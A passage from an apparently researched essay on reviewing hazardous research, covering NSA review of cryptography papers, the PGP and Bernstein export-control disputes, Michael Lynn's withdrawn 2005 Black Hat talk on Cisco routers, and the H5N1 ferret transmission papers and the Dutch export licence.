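Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982. It judged that two had implications for national security, and he says the problems with both were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. He does not say how many authors took part or what changes the agency wanted. By his account, the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 papers is a respectable share of the output for a voluntary scheme. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) already cooperated outside the scheme, routinely sending its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

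Two problem papers out of 46 is weak evidence that dangerous papers were rare, because authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit their work for review. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one that reported a radical breakthrough, would slip through this way and do serious damage. It also disliked reviewing papers that were already with a journal, because the editor and referees would have the manuscript whatever the agency decided.

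The system seems to have done little harm to research. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the NSA made only a few requests for changes, and there appeared to be no long-term chilling effect. The council describes the procedure as still in effect in 1996, whereas Inman recalled that it lasted a decade and then collapsed as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both accounts could be right if the procedure remained available after most authors had stopped using it, but neither the council nor Inman says so. Wallerstein warned that the model might not transfer to other fields, because cryptography had few researchers and few problem papers, and its reviewer was technically expert and used the science every day.

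The agency could also look at research earlier, by reading grant applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Ron Rivest of MIT won an NSF grant and later used the money in developing the RSA encryption system with two colleagues. The NSA had read and approved his application, but according to the agency's internal history, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Nothing suggests that Rivest meant to mislead anyone. An applicant can hardly describe a discovery he has not yet made, so a reviewer can learn little from even an honest proposal.

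The agency was more alert in 1980, when it told the NSF that publishing the probable results of new proposals by Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman would seriously harm national security. It suggested that both men discuss funding with it. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified. The NSF funded him itself, but required him to submit any potentially classifiable results to it before publication and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to this language, and Rivest received his grant only after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording. Unlike the voluntary scheme, the grant terms bound the researcher because he had accepted the money.

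### How a book could leave the country when a disk could not

By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to programs. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a software developer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. He hurried to release it because a Senate bill contained a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages. Zimmermann says in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that he published PGP as free software to forestall any later attempt to suppress it. The program soon spread abroad. The government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for illegal export and dropped it in 1996, after three years.

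Encryption software was on the US Munitions List, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Licences were hard to get for programs that the government could not easily break. Anyone unsure whether an item was on the list could ask the department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.

Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department for two rulings. On 12 February 1994 he submitted *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part Five prints source code, the form of a program that people write and read, for several encryption methods. On 2 March the department ruled that the book was outside its jurisdiction. The ruling expressly excluded two disks, available from Schneier, that apparently held the same code. A week later Karn submitted a disk containing the code from Part Five. The department ruled that the disk was a "defense article",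 in the same legal class as tanks and body armour. Karn appealed twice within the department. The State Department (1994) rejected the first appeal in October 1994, and an assistant secretary rejected the second in June 1995.

Zimmermann decided to print the whole source code of PGP in a book, which a reader could scan back into a computer using optical character recognition, software that turns images of text into text. The government had already allowed the export of Schneier's book. In his own book's preface, dated November 1994, Zimmermann observed that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. He also said that he was applying for a ruling and that it would be interesting to see where the process led. MIT Press published the book in 1995.

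Karn had meanwhile sued, arguing that it was arbitrary to treat the same text differently on paper and on disk. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, ruled against him. The export statute barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the list, so the judge considered only the constitutional claims. He assumed that source code was protected speech, but accepted that the government controlled the disk because it would help foreign targets encrypt their messages, not because of any idea it expressed. Such a rule needed only to serve an important interest without restricting more speech than necessary, and he found that this one did.

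Richey also found it rational to treat the disk and the book differently, because only the disk was machine-readable. Someone could type or scan the printed code, but Karn conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk. Karn had pointed out that the code was already available abroad, through the book and the internet. Richey declined to weigh that argument, reasoning that the president, not a court, decides whether an export harms national security.

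At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put in writing that printed encryption source code was not subject to the export regulations, but that the same code on a disk or CD-ROM was, even if it was publicly available. The bureau explained that it controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity" to encrypt information, not because of anything it might teach a reader. It added that officials were still considering whether to control printed code that a machine could scan, and reserved the option to do so.

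The bureau had therefore seen the gap and left it open for the time being. In *Machine readable form*, a January 1997 message to a cryptography mailing list, Karn (1997) took the rule to mean that anything on paper could be exported freely. He added that if people were "really overt about it", they might goad the government into controlling printed code as well.

Zimmermann's company released version 5 of PGP that summer. MIT offered the program for download from a page that tried to block foreign users. The source code had gone on sale in the United States in mid-June, before the program's release, as 12 printed volumes totaling about 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, and others bought the volumes and took them to Norway to scan. In The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, Schumacher called the operation "perfectly legal" and said that Zimmermann and his company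 had no part in it.

### A lawful test or a defeat of the rule's purpose

Karn and Zimmermann could fairly say they were testing the rule. Karn asked the State Department about the book before he asked about the disk, appealed when he lost, and then went to court. Zimmermann announced his plan in print, including the scanning. Neither relied on the government not knowing the facts. They also had a substantive point, because the line between paper and disk did not match the reason for drawing it. Source code can't encrypt anything, on paper or on disk, until someone compiles it, which means translating it into instructions a computer can run. Scanning the pages produces the same file that the disk contains.

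Richey answered that scanning takes effort. This is a good answer for a single reader, but only one person has to scan a book, and everyone else can then copy the file with almost no effort. The 6,000 pages therefore slowed only Schumacher's volunteers. The exemption for print could delay a program's spread by perhaps a few weeks, which might matter for a military secret but hardly for software that its makers intended to publish worldwide.

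The other reading is that the books were a way to export software, and that free speech was a convenient label. Officials had explained repeatedly that the controls were meant to keep strong encryption away from foreign intelligence targets, and the PGP volumes helped to get it abroad. Few people buy 12 volumes of code just to read them. Zimmermann also published the source code of every version so that outside experts could look for weaknesses. But the code was put on paper because of export law, since experts could have examined it on a screen.

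Both descriptions are accurate, and the books are a clear example of using a gap. The main reason to judge the users leniently is that the government knew about the gap. Six months before the PGP 5 volumes went on sale, the bureau wrote about scannable code and left print exempt. Diffie and the computer scientist Susan Landau suggest a reason in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, where they note that the government stopped short of claiming that code on paper lacked First Amendment protection. To close the gap, officials would have had to ban the export of books, and they evidently preferred to let some software be exported. An author who exploits an oversight takes advantage of the people who wrote the rule, but this is harder to say of an author who does what they considered and decided to permit.

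Karn's email complicates this a little. He saw the danger of provoking a ban, which gave anyone who wanted the exports to continue a reason to keep quiet. But he also remarked that an attempt to control printed code "could prove most interesting", so he may have been hoping for a fight that would give a clear answer about the rule.

In practice, the books mattered less than either side implied. By the time *The Irish Times* described the scanning, someone had already put MIT's version on a server in the Netherlands, presumably by exporting it illegally, so Europeans could get PGP 5 without Schumacher. The scanning gave them a copy obtained legally, which would matter to, say, a university or a bank.

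Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the spread of encryption did less damage than the NSA had feared, because the academic ideas caught on more slowly than he had expected and less foreign traffic was encrypted. Good systems were available, but there was little demand for them outside governments. He also said that, with hindsight, he would have asked how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect private companies' information. This is one official's account of a long period, but he had no motive to play down a danger he had once warned about.

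### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing system more directly. The regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short fixed-length output that no one can turn back into the input. He thought the distinction absurd because it was easy to build an encryption system out of a hash function, and he wrote a short program, Snuffle, to prove it. The source code he gave the State Department left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

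This looks like splitting, since a harmless piece and an uncontrolled piece together make a controlled whole, but Bernstein explained the connection to the reviewer and asked whether he needed a licence to publish. The department replied that he needed one for the source code, for instructions in English and even for his academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said that the paper had been exempt. According to Diffie and Landau, most researchers had simply ignored the law. If they are right, the researchers who openly contested it were few and unusually conscientious.

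Bernstein won in the district court, first against the State Department's regulations and then against the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld his victory by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government could not make them get a licence before exporting source code under a system with so few safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but after a referral there was no time limit, and no court could review the final decision. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that this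 function did not remove the protection the text would otherwise have.

She stressed that the holding was narrow. It did not treat all software as speech, and it left room for controls with clear standards, deadlines and access to a court. This part of the opinion is the most useful to anyone designing hazard review, because in it she objected to how the reviewers had to decide and did not address the hazard itself.

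The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that source code was mainly a tool, because most people who download an encryption program want to use it rather than read it. He treated the exemption for print as evidence that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. He also drew on the case of Peter Junger, a law professor. The government had cleared Junger's textbook on computers for export but required licences for his programs, and a federal judge in Ohio had upheld that distinction. The third judge, Myron Bright, voted with Fletcher but acknowledged the force of Nelson's view. By 1999, judges had reached opposite conclusions about almost the same facts.

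On 30 September 1999 Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the ruling and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. Before the panel met, the Commerce Department changed the regulations again, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court. Bernstein maintained that the new rules were still too burdensome. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, records that in July 2003 the judge held that he had no standing to sue. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, explains that the judge relied on a government lawyer's assurances that officials did not want an email from collaborating researchers every time they changed an algorithm, and that commercial book publishers needed no licence. She left Bernstein free to return to court if the government made a concrete threat against him. The courts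 never settled whether the rules were constitutional.

Karn's case also came under the new regulations. An appeals court sent it back without reversing Richey, so that the lower court could reconsider it after the move to the Commerce Department. Lewis, the Commerce official who classified the disk, maintained that the encryption rules fully satisfied the Constitution and cited Richey's decision in support.

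### Published source code after 2000

The Commerce Department's rule of 14 January 2000 allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength. It also made separate provision for "unrestricted encryption source code" (Federal Register 2000). Diffie and Landau attribute the change mostly to commerce. The internet had created demand for encryption, and American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives when the White House gave way. Open-source software also undermined the controls, because programmers abroad could add encryption to any system whose source code they had. Diffie and Landau describe the Bernstein case as a threat that the government was glad to avoid, and they do not mention the PGP books.

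Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text as of 13 August 2026, the Commerce Department's export regulations do not apply to unclassified technology and software that meet the definition of "published", with two exceptions. The text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which now runs the system, also lets authors send material before publication to people including foreign coauthors, journal editors and reviewers, and the organisers of open conferences. Meyer's objection to the 1977 symposium would therefore largely no longer apply to research under these regulations. The regulations do not cover encryption designed for military use, which stayed on the Munitions List when other encryption moved off it in 1996.

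Encryption software is the first exception, because publication alone does not free it from the regulations. Publicly available source code is exempt if it also meets requirements in a separate section, and so is the corresponding object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. An author who posts an encryption program online today is therefore in a much better position than Zimmermann was in 1991, but still has to check a rule that does not apply to most other software.

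The second exception concerns firearms. In 2020 BIS took over responsibility for many guns from the State Department and kept control of certain files for making them. Publishing software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, doesn't release it from control if it is posted on the internet in an electronic format that is ready to load into a computer-controlled machine. The wording revives the distinction between the book and the disk, since it applies to a file that a machine can use at once and not to a printed description. It is better drafted than the 1996 encryption rule in one respect, because it specifies the step that makes the information dangerous. But someone could still print such a file and scan the pages abroad, as Schumacher's volunteers did with PGP.

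## The Black Hat security talk given after it was withdrawn (2005)

On 27 July 2005, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Michael Lynn presented a way for an attacker to take control of a Cisco router, one of the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. Most experts thought an attacker could do little more than crash one. Lynn had been a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), an Atlanta company that sold tools for finding and blocking weaknesses in computer networks. ISS had approved the talk and then withdrawn it, and Lynn resigned to give it anyway. ISS sued him on the day of the talk, whereas Martin Hellman had understood before he spoke at Cornell in 1977 that Stanford would defend him in court.

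### From approval to withdrawal

In *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb*, Zetter (2005) interviewed Lynn about how the work began. By his account, Cisco announced a fault in January 2005 but refused to give ISS the details, so ISS managers told him to take Cisco's software apart and find out what was wrong. He reported something worse than Cisco had announced. Cisco replied that such an attack was impossible, which annoyed his managers, and they made proving otherwise his next project. In June, Cisco staff came to Atlanta to see the attack work, and Lynn thought they had probably seen his slides on the same visit.

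If Lynn's account is right, he was at one stage more cautious than his employer. ISS managers wanted to give a working version of the attack to all the company's sales engineers. He warned that it would leak, and resigned on the spot when they insisted. ISS persuaded him to stay after this first resignation by letting him decide who could see the attack.

ISS proposed the talk to Black Hat. The conference's founder, Moss (2005), says in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* that the talk passed ISS's internal marketing review three times. Marketing staff presumably asked whether the talk would be good for ISS, not whether it could help an attacker. Lynn said that Cisco became nervous when it saw the talk listed on the conference website. ISS told him at first that someone from Cisco might join him on stage. Later it told him to remove all mention of reverse engineering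 (taking a program apart to learn how it works), cancel the talk, or lose his job. Cisco wanted the talk delayed by a year so that the next version of its router software would be out first.

Cisco and ISS gave different dates for the decision to withdraw the talk. ISS's chief technology officer, Chris Rouland, told Evers (2005), in *Revelation of Cisco flaw stirs up a storm*, that the research team, including Lynn, had cancelled it on Monday 25 July. In eWeek's *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* (2005), a Cisco spokesperson says that both companies had decided against it in early July, and learned only the week before the conference that a draft was in the printed proceedings. If Cisco's date is right, ISS left the talk on the programme for about three weeks after rejecting it. Moss remembered getting "conflicting signals from ISS", which would fit a decision the companies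 reached gradually and explained badly.

Cisco then had the pages cut out of the conference book, which took eight hours according to Lemos (2005), in *Cisco, ISS file suit against rogue researcher*. Lemos and InternetNews' *No Restraint at Black Hat* both say ten pages were removed, while eWeek and Route Fifty's *Cisco and ISS' secrecy ploy is all too revealing* both say 20. The reporters may have counted differently, since ten leaves printed on both sides make 20 pages. LinuxSecurity's *Should Michael Lynn have kept his mouth shut?* puts the number of books at 2,300. Cisco also ordered 2,000 CDs destroyed, according to a press report quoted by the security writer Schneier in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*.

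### The talk

Moss said that Lynn had promised the day before to give a backup talk on internet telephony. Rouland denied that any such talk existed and said the session was supposed to be cancelled. The companies had also prepared their own version of the router talk, without Cisco's code. According to Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), they learned they would not be allowed to present it. Black Hat considered the slot to have been given to Lynn, not to Cisco.

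On Wednesday the audience booed when told that Lynn would speak about telephony. He then announced that he had quit ISS and would talk about Cisco after all. Lemos reports that he resigned less than two hours before going on stage, though Zetter (2005), in *Cisco Security Hole a Whopper*, says he quit on Tuesday. Lynn predicted that both companies would sue him, and he ended by showing his résumé and asking for a job.

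Lynn refused openly on stage, but he relied on hiding his plan beforehand. In eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw* (2005), he admits that he deceived ISS and the organisers on Wednesday by telling them he would comply. Cisco's lawyers had already been talking about a restraining order, and if he had told the truth that morning, they might have obtained one before he could speak. Lynn's lawyer says that Lynn made up his mind only on the morning of the conference, so his promise to Moss the day before may have been sincere.

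### The lawsuit and the agreed injunction

Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat in a federal court in California that afternoon. Lynn's lawyer, Granick (2005), who calls herself "clearly partisan", describes their claims in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'*. None of the claims depended on whether the talk was dangerous. ISS claimed copyright in the slides and said Lynn had broken his nondisclosure agreement. Cisco claimed copyright in the fragments of its code on the slides and said he had revealed trade secrets.

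The trade-secret claim looks weak. Cisco sold the software to anyone who bought a router, and under California law reverse engineering alone is not an improper way to learn a secret. Cisco's licence forbade reverse engineering, but Granick planned to argue that breaking the licence was only a breach of contract. Freedom to Tinker's *Cisco Claims Its Product is a Trade Secret* points out that the complaint alleged that ISS, not Lynn, had agreed to that licence. ISS was one of the two plaintiffs, so it was suing over research that, according to its own complaint, it had no right to do. ISS had a more natural claim to the slides, because Lynn was its employee. But Moss says that Lynn, acting for ISS, had granted Black Hat the copyright two months earlier, and Granick says that the complaint identified no secret belonging to ISS.

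The parties settled within a day, so no court decided any of this. On 28 July the judge entered a permanent injunction whose wording the lawyers had negotiated. Lynn had to hand over his research materials and never again discuss or distribute what he had presented, but he could still study Cisco's products by lawful means. Black Hat had to give up its video. Cisco said it was "gratified with the court's actions", which might suggest that the judge had found in its favour. Granick explained that the terms mostly required things Lynn was willing to do anyway. She added in The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005) that Cisco had "a gazillion dollars" and her client was unemployed. The FBI also made inquiries. A week later Granick wrote that there were no charges and that she expected none.

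### Whether he should have waited

Lynn argued that attackers were already studying Cisco's routers while the people who ran them saw no need to install patches. In April, Cisco had fixed the flaw he used in his demonstration, but he thought it had not told customers how serious the problem was. He also believed that the next version of the operating system would make a large attack easier, so a warning in 2005 would do more good than one a year later. In November, Moss claimed that the talk had led operators to patch thousands of routers, but he did not say how he knew.

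ISS said it withdrew the talk because the research was incomplete and it needed Cisco's help to work out the full impact. The timing makes this hard to accept at face value. ISS had proposed and reviewed the talk, and Lynn said its chief executive had taken him for a beer to praise it a week or so before the reversal. Asked whether Cisco had threatened ISS, Lynn said he thought it was more an exchange of favours. But ISS could also have realised late that its staff had approved something they shouldn't have, and Cisco's engineers knew things about the software that ISS did not.

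Cisco objected that Lynn had ignored the industry's procedures for responsible disclosure. In eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005), a Microsoft manager describes such a policy, which asks researchers to hold back details until the manufacturer has had a chance to release a patch. By that standard Lynn had waited long enough, since the patch was three months old. Cisco also said the talk revealed no new vulnerability, and Route Fifty accused the company of trying to hold two incompatible positions.

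Cisco's two statements are easier to reconcile than Route Fifty allowed. The patch fixed the flaw Lynn used on stage, but his approach could also work with flaws found later, so customers who had installed the patch were possibly still at risk. The patch is therefore a weaker defence of the talk than it first appears, and Cisco's request for more time was reasonable in principle. Whether a year was reasonable depends on how close other people were to the same discovery. Lynn pointed to discussions on Chinese websites and to stolen Cisco source code. Cisco acknowledged only a partial leak of code in 2004, and neither side published enough for an outsider to judge how close others were.

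### What he left out

Lynn held back some of what he knew. Granick writes that he showed no attack code and gave too little information for listeners to write it easily. She reports his claim that Cisco employees who checked the material could not build an attack from it, and says other researchers who saw the talk thought doing so would take a lot of work. Lynn told reporters that he included about five percent of what an attacker would need. Zetter reported that nobody could exploit the flaw from the talk without repeating Lynn's research.

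Much of this evidence comes from Lynn and his lawyer, and there is also evidence on the other side. Cisco maintained that the slides contained code and pointers that might help an attacker, and Lemos reports that Lynn took the audience through the stages of an attack. The talk is best described as a partial release that left out the finished tool but outlined the method.

Leaving out the tool reduced what Bostrom calls the data hazard but did little about the idea hazard, because the most important thing the audience learned was that the attack was possible. Lynn said that nobody had looked for ways to defend routers because nobody thought attackers could run their code on them. The same belief had presumably kept some attackers from trying. Any version of the talk that corrected the defenders' mistake would have corrected the attackers' too. Ward (2005), in *Thanks, Mike Lynn -- Thanks for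 Nothing*, admired Lynn's courage but thought he had set hackers to work on the routers.

### Resignation as a way out of review

ISS had threatened to fire Lynn, but could no longer do so once he resigned. He might still have owed ISS secrecy, and ISS might still have owned the slides, but a former employer has to ask a judge to enforce such claims, and a talk is over in an hour. The injunction worked well on the video, which Black Hat had kept. By November Moss could say that he had no copies left and could not break the order if he tried. But the injunction could not undo the disclosure to the hundreds of people who had heard the talk.

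Cisco's position was even weaker, because it had never employed Lynn and had relied on ISS to control him. The conference could not control him either. It had let Cisco remove the printed pages, but Moss said he would not change how he chose speakers, and asked whether he was supposed to station people by the stage with a hook. Other reviewers have had the same trouble with former staff and with speakers. AI researchers have published after they quit or were fired, and scientists first disclosed the contested H5N1 results in a talk.

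Lynn resigned to give the talk, which meant giving up his salary and facing two large companies and the FBI. This is some evidence that he believed what he said about the danger, but it isn't conclusive, because a famous talk can also help a researcher find another job. His ISS colleague Neel Mehta said that Lynn "had a lot invested in this presentation". An employer can reasonably expect most staff to accept its decision rather than resign, but it can't count on this from the employee who cares most about the work, who may also know the most about it.

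### Suppression that drew attention

The efforts to remove the talk were obvious. The conference book had a gap in it, and eWeek reported strong interest in the session once word of the cancellation got around. After the injunction the slides spread quickly. Granick (2005) recalls on her blog that someone had left them on Black Hat's web server by mistake, which nearly wrecked the settlement. Princeton CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap* reports that by 29 July they were also on Cryptome, a site that publishes secret documents. Other sites took the slides down after legal threats, but Cryptome's administrator says in CIO New Zealand's *Leaked Cisco slides pulled after legal threats* that he never complies with demands sent by email. The Dutch magazine Computable observed that the file reappeared elsewhere as fast as Cisco's lawyers could remove it.

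The lawsuit also gave people a reason to work on the problem. LinuxSecurity carried a report that half a dozen researchers were discussing that week how to break into two Cisco routers in response to the censorship. Schneier (2005), in *More Lynn/Cisco Information*, argued that the companies had made the vulnerability the biggest story of the conference and ensured that someone would build an attack out of spite. This is close to Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression.

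It is harder to say how much of the attention came from the suppression, because a talk on taking over the routers behind most of the internet would have drawn a crowd anyway. The number of downloads also doesn't measure harm. Many of the people who read the slides defended networks for a living, and nobody knows how many attackers learned anything from them.

The case also doesn't show how often employees resign in order to publish, or how often suppression backfires. It became famous because both happened in front of an audience full of reporters. An employee who gives the backup talk makes no news, and neither does a company that stops a talk with a phone call. Lemos mentions researchers in Britain who had received legal threats from the software company Sybase a few months earlier and then negotiated terms for releasing their findings, with far less drama. Even the Lynn affair included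 a removal that seems to have worked. Shortly before the conference, Moss took down the first issue of Black Hat's online newsletter at the request of Lynn and ISS, and in November he asked his readers whether they had noticed.

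## The H5N1 transmission paper and the Dutch export licence

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made an H5N1 avian influenza virus that spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, notes that the true death rate is probably lower, because the figure leaves out unconfirmed cases. Flu researchers study ferrets because ferret airways resemble human ones, so the result suggested that H5N1 could one day cause a human pandemic.

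Fouchier did not play the result down; according to a conference report quoted in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, he said that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid". He had already sent a manuscript to *Science* in August. A second group, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, submitted a similar result to *Nature*. NIH, the US agency for medical research, had funded both groups. Unlike Michael Lynn at Black Hat, Fouchier seems to have defied nobody by giving his talk, because the reviews that caused the dispute had not begun.

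### The board's first decision

*Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, which in October asked the biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, for advice. On 20 December NIH announced that the board had recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions of both papers but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but NSABB had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. In a January article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), board members wrote that their decision was unanimous and that they thought the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. They also wrote that one of the new viruses was still highly pathogenic, meaning highly capable of causing severe disease.

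The board asked for additions as well as cuts. It wanted the authors to explain more clearly the goals and possible health benefits of the research, and to describe the precautions that protected laboratory workers and the public.

In January the authors and other flu researchers agreed to suspend this kind of work for 60 days, and the journals held the papers back. The cuts made sense only if scientists who needed the missing details could get them some other way. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and cut versions under tight security and agreed that cutting these two papers was not viable. Nobody had a workable system for sharing the details confidentially across many countries, and some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group preferred full publication, after a public explanation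 of the research and a review of its safety.

The WHO group had expertise in influenza and public health, but little in security. Gerbrands, a member of the Dutch parliament, complained about this in a debate on 8 March, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). She pointed out that the Rotterdam researchers had been in the group. The health minister, Edith Schippers, replied that specialists in biosecurity and weapons proliferation still had to examine the papers.

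### What changed by March

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, but "not as currently written", because it wanted further scientific clarifications.

The members knew more than they had in December. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the authors had presented unpublished data and clarified important points in Geneva, then revised their papers. The board questioned the authors in person, heard from flu and security experts, and received a classified briefing and unpublished information about the spread of the virus. Some of what members learned was therefore not in either version of the manuscripts.

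They also had a different understanding of how dangerous the viruses were. In March the majority concluded that the work did not appear to have produced a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. This conflicted with what board members had written in January. The paper *Science* eventually published reported that none of the ferrets infected through the air died.

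It is hard to say how much of this change came from new data and how much from clearer writing. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, said that both authors had revised their manuscripts to clarify their results, while *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, mentions additional data. These accounts could both be right if the first version had left readers with an exaggerated idea of the virus and the authors used further data to correct it. The clarification did not convince the six dissenters, who read the same revised manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as pathogenic as the natural strain, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term.

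The majority also saw more benefit in publishing than the board had in December. New information about how H5N1 was evolving in nature suggested that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka says he believes a better understanding of what the work meant for public health influenced the board's decision. The dissenters answered that surveillance was too weak to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and that viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory. One of them, Michael Osterholm, wrote in a letter quoted in CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* that the meeting's agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration of the manuscripts".

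The reversal also had a cause unrelated to the revisions. In December the board had chosen a compromise of publishing the conclusions and sharing the details privately, but by March this no longer looked possible. John Holdren, the White House science adviser, told a congressman that officials had found serious legal and procedural obstacles to sharing the full papers only with selected scientists. The board also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and would cooperate less on influenza. A member who had favoured the compromise could therefore have voted for full publication in March without thinking the paper any safer.

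The votes give some indication of which reasons mattered. Six members accepted Kawaoka's paper but rejected Fouchier's, explaining that Kawaoka's was less immediately useful for causing harm because he had worked with less virulent strains. Surveillance, international cooperation and the failure of the compromise would not explain this difference, since they were arguments for publishing both papers. The twelve in the majority did not rank their reasons. From their report, I think the new view of the virus's pathogenicity was essential, because they warned that they would have to consider the matter again if there were any added information on making a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne.

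### Clarification or reframing

The revised paper described the risk in milder terms than the first version, as a paper reframed to get past review would. But the board had asked for the added explanation, and it received further data along with the new wording. It had also read the earlier version and could ask the authors why they had changed it, and it still did not accept the revised text as it stood. On this evidence, the revision was legitimate clarification, whether or not the twelve members it persuaded were right.

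Asking for more about benefits was still a questionable way to improve the review, because an author can easily add a paragraph on how the research will help surveillance, and a board can't check that prediction before it votes. Such a paragraph may help readers of the published paper, but it shouldn't make the reviewers more confident about publishing. The data on how sick the ferrets became were better evidence because other experts could examine them.

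Fouchier came closer to reframing when he described the purpose of his work. He argued that it was basic research, which European export law exempted. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, told Arms Control Law that at other times Fouchier presented the work as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines. Van der Bruggen found this "not so coherent". Enemark thinks scientists in general are tempted to call the same work applied when they want public funding and basic when they want to avoid export controls.

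The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict. A researcher can want to understand how a virus spreads and also hope the answer will help people make vaccines. Fouchier made both claims publicly, so officials could compare them. But the legal exemption depended on the work's main purpose, which is harder to establish when an author emphasises different purposes to different audiences.

### Why a manuscript needed an export licence

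Even after the American board approved publication, Fouchier needed an export licence from the Dutch government. Officials had approved his laboratory work years earlier, after checking that the laboratory protected its staff and contained the virus. They had not considered whether the experiment was worth doing or who might read the results. The Netherlands had no equivalent of NSABB, and Schippers told parliament she was uncomfortable about having to look to the American board. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication, according to Arms Control Law, and export control was their only legal tool.

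EU Council Regulation 428/2009 required a licence to send listed dual-use items out of the European Union. The list included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and the related "technology", defined as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Emailing such information to a recipient outside the EU counted as exporting it. The regulation exempted information already in the public domain and basic scientific research. It defined basic scientific research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not directed mainly at a specific practical aim. Under Dutch law, exporting without a licence could bring six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Enemark describes the H5N1 paper as the first case in which anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

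Henk Bleker, the junior minister in charge of export licences, defended the requirement in the debate of 8 March. He argued that publishing in *Science*, an American journal, meant exporting the information. For the time being, he would also treat publication in a Dutch or other European journal as an export, because some of its readers would be outside Europe. He admitted that this was open to argument. Ormel, a Christian Democrat, observed that on this reasoning an author would need a licence to publish in the *Barneveldse Krant*, a local newspaper. US export rules, by contrast, exempt most published research.

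Bleker replied that it would be an illusion to think export law could control every scientific publication. But H5N1 was on the list, so the government had to consider whether the technology could leave the EU. When deciding on a licence, he would weigh security, the risk that the information would reach the wrong people, scientific freedom and public health. In a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government said the licence requirement was meant to prevent the misuse of knowledge to develop a biological weapon. It extended the requirement to a third manuscript, which Fouchier and Kawaoka had written with a British researcher.

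### From open refusal to an application under protest

On 17 April Fouchier announced that he would send *Science* the revised paper without a licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) quotes him as saying, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript." He did not want to set a precedent, and he was prepared to go to court if the government insisted on censorship. He also argued that the First Amendment protected *Science*, so the Dutch government could not stop publication once the journal had the paper. Even if he was right, Fouchier himself would still have been in Rotterdam and open to prosecution.

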